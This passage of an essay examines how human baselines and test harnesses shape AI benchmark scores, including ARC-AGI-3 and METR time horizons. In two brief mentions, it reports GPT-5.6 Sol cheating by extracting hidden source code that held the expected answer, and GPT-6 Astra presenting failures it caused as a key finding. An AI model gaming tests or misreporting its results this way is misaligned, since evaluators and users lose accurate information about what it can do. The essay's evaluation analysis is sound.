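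The wider public does much worse. Researchers recruited 1,729 people online, who averaged 64% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks. The same answers give a human score of 99% if we count a task as solved whenever at least one of the ten people assigned to it succeeded.

ARC Prize lists a human score of 100% for ARC-AGI-2, which has the second meaning. Typically, nine or ten people tried each task, and ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two people had solved within two attempts, which guaranteed the 100%.

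Average scores on ARC-AGI-2 are far lower, and they depend on which tasks are included. About 4.8 people solved each of the leaderboard's 120 semi-private tasks, an average of 53% if nine people tried each task or 48% if ten did. ARC Prize has also given an average of 60%, but has not made clear which tasks that covers. Another average, 75%, includes the public training tasks, which were easier and had about 6.4 solvers each. It also counts single test grids instead of whole tasks, and about a third of the tasks had more than one grid. An AI system that scores 55% is therefore far below "human" on the leaderboard but roughly level with the average participant.

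ARC-AGI-3 kept the rule that two people must solve everything, but its 100% also stands for a level of efficiency, the human baseline in the RHAE formula. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games. OpenAI was defending its own model's low scores, so it had a reason to point out that people fall short too. But ARC Prize's published table of results makes the estimate plausible, since players finished the game in only 145 of the 342 recorded plays of the public games (42%).

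GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI was defending, scored 38.3% on the same games with the company's preferred settings. That is well under half of human performance by the official baseline, but 80% of the average tester's score. The average tester would probably score below 48% on the private games, because ARC Prize made those games harder for both people and AI.

### Who played ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize tested members of the public in person at a centre in San Francisco, in 90-minute sessions. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, participants received $115 to $140 for attending, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, had never seen it before, and could not return to earlier levels. The testers asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and stopped it after 30. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

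The $5 bonus rewarded people for leaving a hard game and trying an easier one. Some participants did this, rushing through the games with little effort, and ARC Prize excluded their sessions. It attributed their behaviour to a misunderstanding of the incentives, though they may have understood them correctly. Excluding these sessions makes sense if the aim is to measure what people can do when they try, but the results then describe only players who were willing to persist.

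ARC Prize has published two participant totals. The paper reports 486 unique participants, who made 2,893 attempts across 414 candidate games, many of which never became part of the benchmark. The announcement of the public dataset gives 458 as the size of the controlled study. ARC Prize does not explain the difference of 28, which could come from excluded sessions or a different cut-off date.

According to the paper, each game's baseline comes from exactly ten people, not from either total. However, the table for the public games lists 10 to 15 plays for 24 of the games and 54 for the other, lp85.

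ARC Prize calls the study "controlled" and the panel for each game "uncontrolled". Both words are accurate, because everyone played under the same conditions but ARC Prize did not balance the groups by age, education or anything else. The participants had varied jobs and backgrounds, but all of them could get to a test centre in San Francisco and were willing to spend 90 minutes there for about $130. They may be better or worse at puzzle games than the average adult, and testing more people from the same pool would not show which.

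### A baseline that combines different people

ARC Prize sets the baseline separately for each level, so different people can supply the median count on different levels. Suppose three people play a game with three levels:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Total actions | RHAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 10 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 84% |
| Player B | 20 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 77% |
| Player C | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 | 98% |
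| Median on each level | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 100% |

Each player is fast on one level, typical on another and slow on the third. Each uses 60 actions in total, the same as the baseline, but none scores 100%.

Combining different players' best results makes the gap much wider. *ARC-AGI-3* also reports a "best first-run playthrough", which takes the lowest action count on each level, regardless of who achieved it. In the example, this playthrough would take 30 actions, half as many as any of the three players needed.

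A strong player may beat the median on most levels of a game, and some may well score 100% on that game. The public replays would show how many did. Across the whole benchmark, however, the human who scores 100% is almost certainly a composite of several players, because the 486 participants averaged about six recorded attempts each and there are 135 games.

In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calls Astra's result effectively on a par with people, because it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. This understates the result, since a typical player who finished every level would beat the median on only about half of them.

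### How much ten results can tell

Even a perfectly chosen panel of ten gives only a rough estimate of what a typical person would do. Suppose ten people finish a level in 14, 16, 18, 19, 21, 24, 26, 30, 38 and 60 actions. Their upper median is 24, but the median for all comparable people may be quite different.

Each randomly chosen player has an even chance of landing on either side of the population median, as in a coin toss. The median can be below the panel's second-best count only if no more than one of the ten players landed below it. It can be above the second-worst only if no more than one landed above it. Each of these has a probability of 11/1,024, the same arithmetic as in the corridor with the hidden exit:

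P(median lies between second-best and second-worst) = 1 − 2 × 11/1,024 = 97.9%

The 98% interval in this example therefore runs from 16 to 38 actions. An agent that takes 24 actions scores 100% against the panel's median, but its score should be 44% if the population median is 16, or the maximum of 115% if it is 38. Using the third-best and third-worst results narrows the interval to between 18 and 30 actions but lowers the confidence to 89%.

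The launch baseline for this level would have been 16, at the edge of the interval. The second-best of ten counts is as high as the population median only about 1% of the time. ARC Prize meant that baseline to represent strong play, and it did. Readers who took "human" to mean a typical person were comparing AI with a figure that was barely consistent with the data on typical players. The median that replaced it fits that reading better, but it is still uncertain.

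Some levels have even less data, because the ranking leaves out people who did not finish. Only two of the 14 people who played bp35 completed its last level. There is just a 50% chance that the median for everyone capable of finishing it lies between two people's counts.

A small panel also limits what ARC Prize can say about difficulty. It calls its entry rule an "easy for humans" threshold, but a game that only one person in ten could finish would still pass:

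P(at least two of ten finish) = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 26%

If exactly two of ten people finish a game, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of people who could finish it is 6% to 51%. Two independent solvers are good evidence for ARC Prize's main claim, that people can finish the game, but they are weak evidence that most people would.

A larger panel narrows these ranges. With 100 results, the population median lies between the 40th and 61st in the ranking with about 96% confidence, so the interval covers the middle fifth of the results instead of nearly all of them. *PICon* (2026), which compares AI systems playing human characters with real people, recruited participants in five waves and checked the human averages after each. It stopped at 63 people, when the averages no longer differed significantly between waves. That is a weak test of stability, because small samples rarely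 produce significant differences. It also can't detect bias that all the waves share. Participants recruited people they knew, so every wave may have missed the same kinds of people, a limitation that *PICon* acknowledges.

Readers often can't judge this uncertainty because reports leave out the size of the panel. In the *HumanVQA* audit of visual benchmarks, 28 of the 49 reports with a human baseline didn't give the number of participants. *HumanVQA* points out that the human studies may have been careful, but readers can't tell from the reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them. For experts, it also asks for their field and their education or professional experience.

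### Choosing the reference group

No single group is right for every benchmark. The right choice depends on the claim that the score should support.

| Human reference | What an AI system shows by matching it |
|---|---|
| Average adult, counting those who fail | It does as well on these tasks as an ordinary person |
| Median finisher | It is as efficient as a typical person who can do the task |
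| Skilled professional | Its work on these tasks meets the standard of the trade |
| Best expert | Few people, if any, could do better |

ARC-AGI-3 defines human level by the median finisher. This is a reasonable reference for how quickly a successful player learns a game, but readers can mistake it for the average adult. On bp35's last level, the median includes only the one in seven players who got that far.

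Researchers can avoid choosing one group by publishing results for several. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tested high-school students, PhD students and IT engineers separately, with 12 people in each group. Readers can pick the comparison they need, but 12 results per group are hardly more informative than ARC Prize's ten.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, argues for comparing AI systems with a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. It divides intelligence into ten abilities, such as memory, reasoning and attention. For each ability, testers would report the percentage of people in the sample that the AI system outperforms. To match at least half of the sample on every ability, a system would have to reach the median on all ten, so excelling at nine would not make up for a poor score on the tenth.

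A percentile is easier to interpret than a ratio. An RHAE of 64% means that an agent took 25% more actions than the median finisher on a level. That agent may rank below nearly everyone if people's action counts are close together, or only slightly below the middle if they are spread out.

The education requirement is harder to justify. DeepMind argues that real-world situations call for knowledge and abilities that people usually develop in adulthood and through schooling. That reasoning suits a test of office work, but many adults never finished secondary school, and there is less reason to exclude them from the baseline for a puzzle game that requires no language or cultural knowledge. A score based on DeepMind's sample would support a claim about educated adults, not about people in general.

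*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* goes further and takes the whole world population as its reference. It rates the difficulty of a question by the share p of all people who would answer it correctly:

difficulty level = −log_B(p)

If the base B is 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, and one that 1% can answer is at level 2. Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so the researchers take results from school and reasoning tests and ask a language model to estimate how everyone else would have done. The model has to allow for differences in age, schooling, health and language, and for what people forget after leaving school. When the researchers used subgroups' results to predict the results of everyone who took the same test, the best versions of the method made small errors. This is encouraging, but it can't confirm the estimates for people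 unlike anyone in the data.

At the top of the range, the best expert is hard to find. An AI system that outperforms only 74% of a population would still beat all ten members of a randomly chosen panel about 5% of the time, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Beating all ten therefore supports, with 95% confidence, only the claim that the system outperforms roughly three quarters of people like them. To show with the same confidence that it outperforms 99%, it would have to beat all of 299 randomly chosen people. DeepMind's proposal recommends the 99th percentile over the sample's maximum because the maximum's uncertainty is difficult to measure.

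Some benchmarks have no human reference except the answer key, and people may disagree with it. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, 117 people answered questions from nine tests of subjects such as humour, morality and social understanding. They agreed with the answer key 69.7% of the time on average, but only 45% of the time, which is below chance, on a test of whether remarks were supportive. A system that matched the key on every question in that test would appear superhuman while contradicting most people. The researchers therefore distinguish human-level systems, which match people's accuracy, from human-like systems, which also share their errors, doubts and disagreements.

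### One model against several human standards

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, shows how much the standard can matter. One of its results is on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare the AI system's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. The score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for the model at high effort, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

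A second freelancer as skilled as the first would score less than 100% on this index. If evaluators always named a winner, the second freelancer would win half the time and score 50%. Ties count as successes, so if evaluators called a fifth of the projects ties, the score would be 60%. A score of 41.3% may therefore be closer to professional level than it looks. Testers could find the exact target by giving the same projects to a second group of freelancers.

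The research group Epoch AI used its own staff as the standard for tasks they do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders check each result against the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) report that the best models met 65% of the requirements in the first round. They warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set the limits of an experiment so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

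Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported the second round in November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached contractor level in analysing a data centre. An employer who hires contractors for such work and one who assigns it to staff could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same output.

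The choice of tasks also affects the headline result that no model met the standard. Before publishing the October results, Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. The benchmark therefore measures AI on the work that Epoch still needs people for, and AI can do some of Epoch's other work even though no model met the standard here.

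Fable 5.2's results don't isolate the effect of using freelancers, contractors or employees as the reference, because the tasks and grading also differed. Freelancers receive a finished brief, while employees often have to work out what needs doing. For this reason, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even a high score on the Remote Labor Index would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

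## How should people who fail or give up be counted?

A human baseline also depends on how testers treat people who never finish. ARC Prize leaves them out when it counts actions, and METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, leaves them out when it measures how long software tasks take people. If most people fail a task, the baseline includes only those who did best at it, so the task looks easier for people than it is.

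### Two finishers out of fourteen

In ARC Prize's table of public games, all ten players finished r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. An agent that matches the median finisher on every level scores 100% in both games, even though it has equalled a typical player in r11l and finished a game that 12 of 14 people failed or gave up on in bp35. In 15 of the 25 public games, fewer than half of the plays ended in a win. If ARC Prize ranked everyone who started those games and put the non-finishers last, the median player would have no action count for the final level.

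The number of people behind the baseline shrinks as a game goes on. Twelve people tried sp80, which has six levels. Seven completed level 2, five completed level 4 and two completed level 6. Those two were probably better at the game than the ten who had dropped out, so the human standard tends to get stricter with each level and is strictest on the last, which also has the most weight in the score.

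ARC Prize also excluded the sessions of people who rushed through games for the $5 bonus. This hardly changes the baseline on levels those people never completed, but it can change the completion rate. Suppose 14 people play a game, two finish, and the testers decide that four of the others weren't trying. Excluding those four raises the completion rate from 14% to 20%. That is fair if the four made no effort. But a player who is lost may also press a few keys and leave, and testers who already know who failed may be too quick to decide that such a player wasn't trying. A rule fixed in advance, such as a minimum number of actions, would reduce that risk.

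### From human times to a time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses an AI system's ability in human working time. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours describe how difficult the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take people a few seconds, and 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. The other five are long machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. No task is longer than 30 hours.

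METR pays professionals to do the tasks and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years of relevant experience on average, generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and work as quickly as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the typical number of attempts at about four per task. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n completion times. This gives a single very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few valid times and relied on an expert's figure.

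Each AI agent attempts every task several times, usually six or eight. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives one half. The length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time is:

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

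If h is four hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is one hour. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, the 80% horizons were roughly one-fifth as long as the 50% horizons.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% horizon does not mean an even chance of success on every task of that length.

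One curve has to fit tasks of every length, so an agent's failures on easy tasks can raise its 50% horizon. In a March 2026 note, METR rescored every failure by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. This lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to fit occasional failures on easy tasks and could fall more steeply on hard ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

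### Models that outgrew the suite

The best models had reached the limit of Time Horizon 1.1 by the spring of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave Opus 4.6's time horizon as 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. She added that METR had to guess human times more often for long tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

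Deciding which AI attempts to count has also become difficult. In June, METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR has to decide whether such an attempt is a success, a failure or no evidence either way, much as it does when a person gives up.

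METR updated its measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which described those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the leading models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

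A 40-hour week is well above the 16-hour limit and longer than any task in Time Horizon 1.1. The newest models have therefore exceeded what that suite can measure, and the week-long figure relies on the added tasks. Good human times for tasks of that length are expensive to collect. METR's contractors have earned $50 to $100 an hour, so four people who each spend 40 hours on one task would cost $8,000 to $16,000, before bonuses and assuming all four succeed.

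### Four people finish and four do not

Suppose eight people attempt a task. Four finish, in 2, 3, 4 and 6 hours, and the other four are still unfinished when they stop at 8 hours. METR's method uses only the finishers:

(2 × 3 × 4 × 6)^(1/4) = 3.5 hours

The median for all eight is much longer. It lies above 6 hours, because the fourth-fastest person needed 6 hours and the fifth needed more than 8. The suite would list the task as taking a morning, even though half the group could not finish it in a full working day.

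METR leaves failures out because, as it explained in a January 2026 note, people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's length. Some lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for unclear reasons. A web developer's failure to finish a cryptography task is little evidence of how long a cryptographer would need. METR also acknowledged that different conventions for human times could change a time horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would by itself raise average task times by about 25%.

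Survival analysis can use unfinished attempts without assuming how they would have ended. Medical researchers developed it for studies that end while some patients are still alive. If someone stops after five hours, the method assumes only that they needed more than five hours to finish. Its simplest version, the Kaplan–Meier method, goes through the finishing times in order. At each one, it calculates what share of the people still working did not finish then, and it multiplies those shares together.

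Suppose the same four people finish, but the other four stop at 2.5, 5, 8 and 8 hours:

| Time | People still working | Finish now | Estimated share who need longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8 | 1 | 7/8 = 88% |
| 3 hours | 6 | 1 | 88% × 5/6 = 73% |
| 4 hours | 5 | 1 | 73% × 4/5 = 58% |
| 6 hours | 3 | 1 | 58% × 2/3 = 39% |

The person who stopped at 2.5 hours counts towards the first row but not the later ones. The estimated share falls below half at 6 hours, so the estimated median is 6 hours.

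When all four non-finishers stop at 8 hours, the share is exactly 50% from 6 hours onwards, and the method can't narrow down the median further. An assumption about how much people's times vary makes a single estimate possible. METR estimates that 80% of successful attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. If times follow a lognormal distribution of that width, the best-fitting median for the eight attempts is about 7 hours, twice the finishers' geometric mean.

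These estimates are reliable only if people who stop at a given moment would have done as well as those who carry on. That assumption is reasonable when their internet connection failed, but if they stopped because they were stuck, it is wrong and the true median is longer than the estimate. Wrong answers are harder to interpret. A person who submits one after an hour did need more than an hour, but they believed they had finished, and nobody knows how long they would have taken to find the mistake. Others lack knowledge that they could not gain during the session, however long it lasted. The task has no finishing time for them, so testers should report the success rate separately from the finishing times.

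METR's reasons for discarding failures are therefore also reasons to distrust survival analysis. But leaving the failures out also requires assuming that the people who failed would have needed about as long as those who succeeded. This may be close enough for people with the wrong background, if the baseline is supposed to represent specialists, but it is plainly false for people who had the right background and ran out of time.

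*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that taking failed human attempts into account raised the AI models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks the models had already solved now counted as longer. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task is 40% longer than METR thought, every model's horizon rises by 40% and the growth rate stays the same. The doubling time would change only if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, because METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people.

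Other errors in the human times make the AI models' horizons look too long. In its March note, METR points out that the longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than labeled, because a task whose time was overestimated is more likely to rank among the longest. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out a figure anywhere from 0% to 60%. This correction and ErnestScribbler's correction for failures could roughly cancel out.

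### Outsiders, maintainers and hourly pay

The best-known critique of METR's human times also holds that they are too long. The central evidence in *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's article in Transformer, is a small test that METR ran itself. METR's contractors and engineers both worked on issues from METR's code, and the engineers, who maintained that code, were 5 to 18 times as fast as the contractors.

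METR accepts that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because professionals usually know far more about their projects than its contractors do. It recommends reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. The AI agents also start without that knowledge, so the comparison is fair. Witkin answers that employers mostly give work to people who are likely to be good at it, and that a five-hour horizon is misleading if a suitable engineer would need only one hour.

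Contractors are the better reference for comparing the ability of a person and a model that are both new to the material, while maintainers are the better reference for a company that wants to know how much of its engineers' time a model can replace. If the test on METR's code were typical, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of a maintainer's time. The gap between contractors and maintainers is probably smaller for most of the suite, because METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, so familiarity with a project helps less.

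A comparison with companies' internal work supports the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolated horizons are other people's projections, not METR's measurements, and real projects are messier than METR's tasks, so workers' familiarity with their own projects can explain only part of the difference.

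Witkin also objects that METR rewarded people for being slow by paying them by the hour, but this is too confident, because METR also paid bonuses for success and speed. A contractor who succeeded received half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone had spent on the task, and the fastest received a further bonus at the full rate. If a contractor earns $80 an hour and the average time is four hours, finishing an hour sooner loses $80 in wages, while the bonus for being fastest is $320. Hurrying pays if it raises the chance of winning that bonus by more than 25 percentage points, which is possible with only three or four competitors. It pays more often if the contractor can spend the spare hour on another paid task. Still, the scheme gave most people a weak reason to hurry, which is a fault in a timing study.

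Hourly pay also affects who gives up. METR's contractors kept earning while they were stuck, whereas ARC Prize's bonus rewarded people for moving on to an easier game. Completion rates from the two benchmarks therefore reflect different incentives to persist as well as different tasks.

Some of the recorded time had little to do with difficulty. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. This may be one reason why, as Nguyen and Fithian found, tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. For a model, going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

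For Witkin, such flaws make it impossible to draw any meaningful conclusion from the benchmark, including about the rate of progress. He argues that suitable experts might save a lot of time on long tasks and hardly any on short ones. Suppose experts match METR's contractors on one-minute tasks but finish eight-hour tasks in one hour. Going from one minute to eight hours takes 8.9 doublings, and going from one minute to one hour takes 5.9. A horizon that METR sees doubling every four months would then double every six:

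4 × 8.9 / 5.9 = 6 months

That is a substantial correction, and METR's data can't rule it out. Even with the correction, the horizon still quadruples every year. The critique therefore weakens the claim that a particular model can do a certain number of hours of human work much more than it weakens the claim that models are improving quickly.

### Comparing success rates directly

People's failures can also be part of the measurement. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to fit the same kind of curve to the success rates of people and of an AI model, then finds the task length at which the curves cross. The model is more reliable than people only on tasks shorter than this. By this measure, the AI horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

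Each curve has a starting level a and a steepness b, with task length t in minutes:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log₂ t))

The curves cross where:

log₂ t = (a for AI − a for people) / (b for AI − b for people)

For people, a is 2.55 and b is 0.39, while for GPT-5 they are 4.1 and 0.58. Calculated from unrounded figures, the two curves cross at 269 minutes, or about four and a half hours. The human curve falls to 50% at 98 minutes and GPT-5's at 137 minutes, so METR's contractors had a shorter 50% horizon than GPT-5.

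The crossing point becomes unstable when the two curves are almost equally steep, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Halving the difference in steepness doubles log₂ t, which squares the number of minutes. GPT-5's 269 minutes would become about 72,000, or 50 days. Claude Opus 4.5 had a steepness of 0.40 against 0.38 for people, which put its crossing point at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The post warns against taking that figure literally. The instability also helps explain the fast doubling time, since the crossing point rises sharply as the steepness of a model's curve approaches that of the human curve.

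The human curve depends heavily on how hard people tried. METR places little weight on its contractors' success rates because their incentives to succeed were too weak. Attempts also ended after eight hours, so success rates for longer tasks partly reflect the time limit. The fitted human success rate on 16-hour tasks is 22%. If better-motivated people had succeeded half the time, Opus 4.5's crossing point would fall from 800,000 years to 36 minutes.

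The success rates would change far less. With the rounded figures above, GPT-5 succeeds on 66% of one-hour tasks and people on 56%. On eight-hour tasks, the rates are 26% and 28%. Stronger incentives might raise the human rates by 10 or 20 points. People could then match or beat GPT-5 on one-hour tasks, and their small lead on eight-hour tasks would widen, but no result would change by a factor of billions. METR could measure this effect by repeating some tasks with people who are paid mostly for succeeding, have well over eight hours, and say why they stopped if they don't finish.

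## Do people and AI systems take the same test?

Pay, time limits and session rules affected the human results, and an AI system's harness similarly affects its score. The best-documented dispute over a harness is about what models could remember in ARC-AGI-3.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol kept starting again

At the launch in March 2026, ARC Prize gave every model the same system prompt and allowed no custom harness, The Decoder reported. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. All three scores are for the semi-private set, which consists of games that ARC Prize does not publish but has to send to the model companies' servers during a test.

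OpenAI was puzzled because Sol had solved old problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. Its researchers looked through some of the model's attempts and saw it spend a long time on each action without making progress. They blamed much of this on two features of the official harness.

The model, Sol, reasons privately before each move, and the harness discarded that reasoning right after the move. On the next turn, Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again.

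The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. One screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, each taking at least one character, so the history could hold at most 42 screens. Level 6 of vc33 takes about 50 actions, so a model could lose the start of the level before finishing it, along with the earlier levels where it had learned the controls. Forgetting is especially harmful in this benchmark because an agent that wastes too many moves on one level never reaches the next.

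OpenAI changed the setup so that Sol kept its private reasoning from one move to the next. Instead of dropping old messages, the new setup used compaction, which means summarising a long conversation and continuing from the summary. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

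OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in the result. It published only the combined effect, so we can't tell whether the reasoning or the summaries helped more. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. The two sides also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had connected to the model through an older interface that lacked some newer features.

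Neither of OpenAI's two figures can be compared directly with the official 7.8%, because the games were different. Comparing 38.3% with 7.8% would make a threefold improvement look fivefold. It is also unclear which set of games is harder. ARC Prize intended the unpublished games to be harder, and Sol scored lower on them, but ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now describes the public games as the harder set.

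### ARC Prize tests both harnesses

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in two setups. ARC Prize's own "standard" harness keeps only the model's notes. The "provider adapter" uses the model company's memory features, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction, the two settings OpenAI had asked for.

| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider's harness |
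|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The provider's harness made Astra score higher and cost less at every reasoning setting. It also made the choice of setting hardly matter, as scores varied by only about three points across settings, compared with 45 with the standard harness.

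The score in the bottom row rose by 61 points, even though Astra may have had no private reasoning to preserve at that setting. If so, much of the benefit may come from keeping a better record of the game. ARC Prize could check this by testing retained reasoning and compaction separately.

In the run that beat the median human finisher on 96% of levels, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient with their actions than AI, even after AI learned to solve the games. Instead, it found that frontier models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

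### What changed between 7.8% and 99.9%

OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9%, as the news site EconoTimes (2026) noted. ARC Prize's *Results* lists that score (as 99.95%) in the same column as GPT-5.6's 7.78%. Both the model and the harness changed between the two scores, but the shared column makes it look as if a new generation of models alone gained 92 points in eight weeks.

The standard harness provides a fairer comparison, since it appears to follow the same minimal design as the one that gave Sol 7.8%. Both models were at their maximum reasoning setting:

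7.8% (Sol, standard) → 62.7% (Astra, standard) → 98.6% (Astra, provider's)

Counted this way, the new model added 55 points and the harness another 36, but these shares depend on which change is counted first. If the provider's harness had raised Sol to 30% on these games, it would account for the first 22 points and the new model for the remaining 69. Separating the two effects would require a fourth result, Sol's score on the semi-private games with the provider's harness.

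Even under the less favorable conditions, Astra scored eight times as high as Sol had two months earlier.

### One interface for all, or each model's normal settings

ARC Prize says its standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and that a future AGI ought to be able to solve the games that way. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, but the model has to decide what to remember. Testers can also read everything the model carries forward. Astra wrote its notes in a compact private notation, in which "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded the player's position, load and direction. By contrast, ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the provider's harness preserves.

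OpenAI answers that a benchmark always measures the model together with its settings. It trains its models to reason privately and to use that reasoning on later turns, and it runs them that way in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex. A customer who wants to know how well the model learns an unfamiliar task will use it with its normal memory, so a test without that memory is a poor guide to the results the customer will get.

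The same interface can disadvantage some models more than others. Faisal reported standard-harness scores from the results ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026. The table compares them with scores from the provider's harness. Claude Fable 5.2's second figure comes from ARC Prize's results list and must also be from the provider's harness, because the model's standard-harness score was much lower.

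| Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

Fable leads with one harness and GPT-6.2 Astra with the other. The three models score within three points of each other when they use their own memory features. Without those features, the gap between first and last is 31 points, so the standard harness mostly measures how well a model makes up for the missing memory by taking notes. That is a real skill, but someone choosing a model for daily use may not need a model that has it.

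The provider's harness makes the comparison with people fairer. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it tries to replicate "the exact same testing procedure" for people and AI. Human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so a model that loses its reasoning after every move takes a harder test than they did, and its score measures how well it performs under that handicap.

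ARC Prize now reports both scores. Readers comparing two models need to check that both used the same harness, and those comparing a model with people should look at the higher score first.

### Harnesses built for the games

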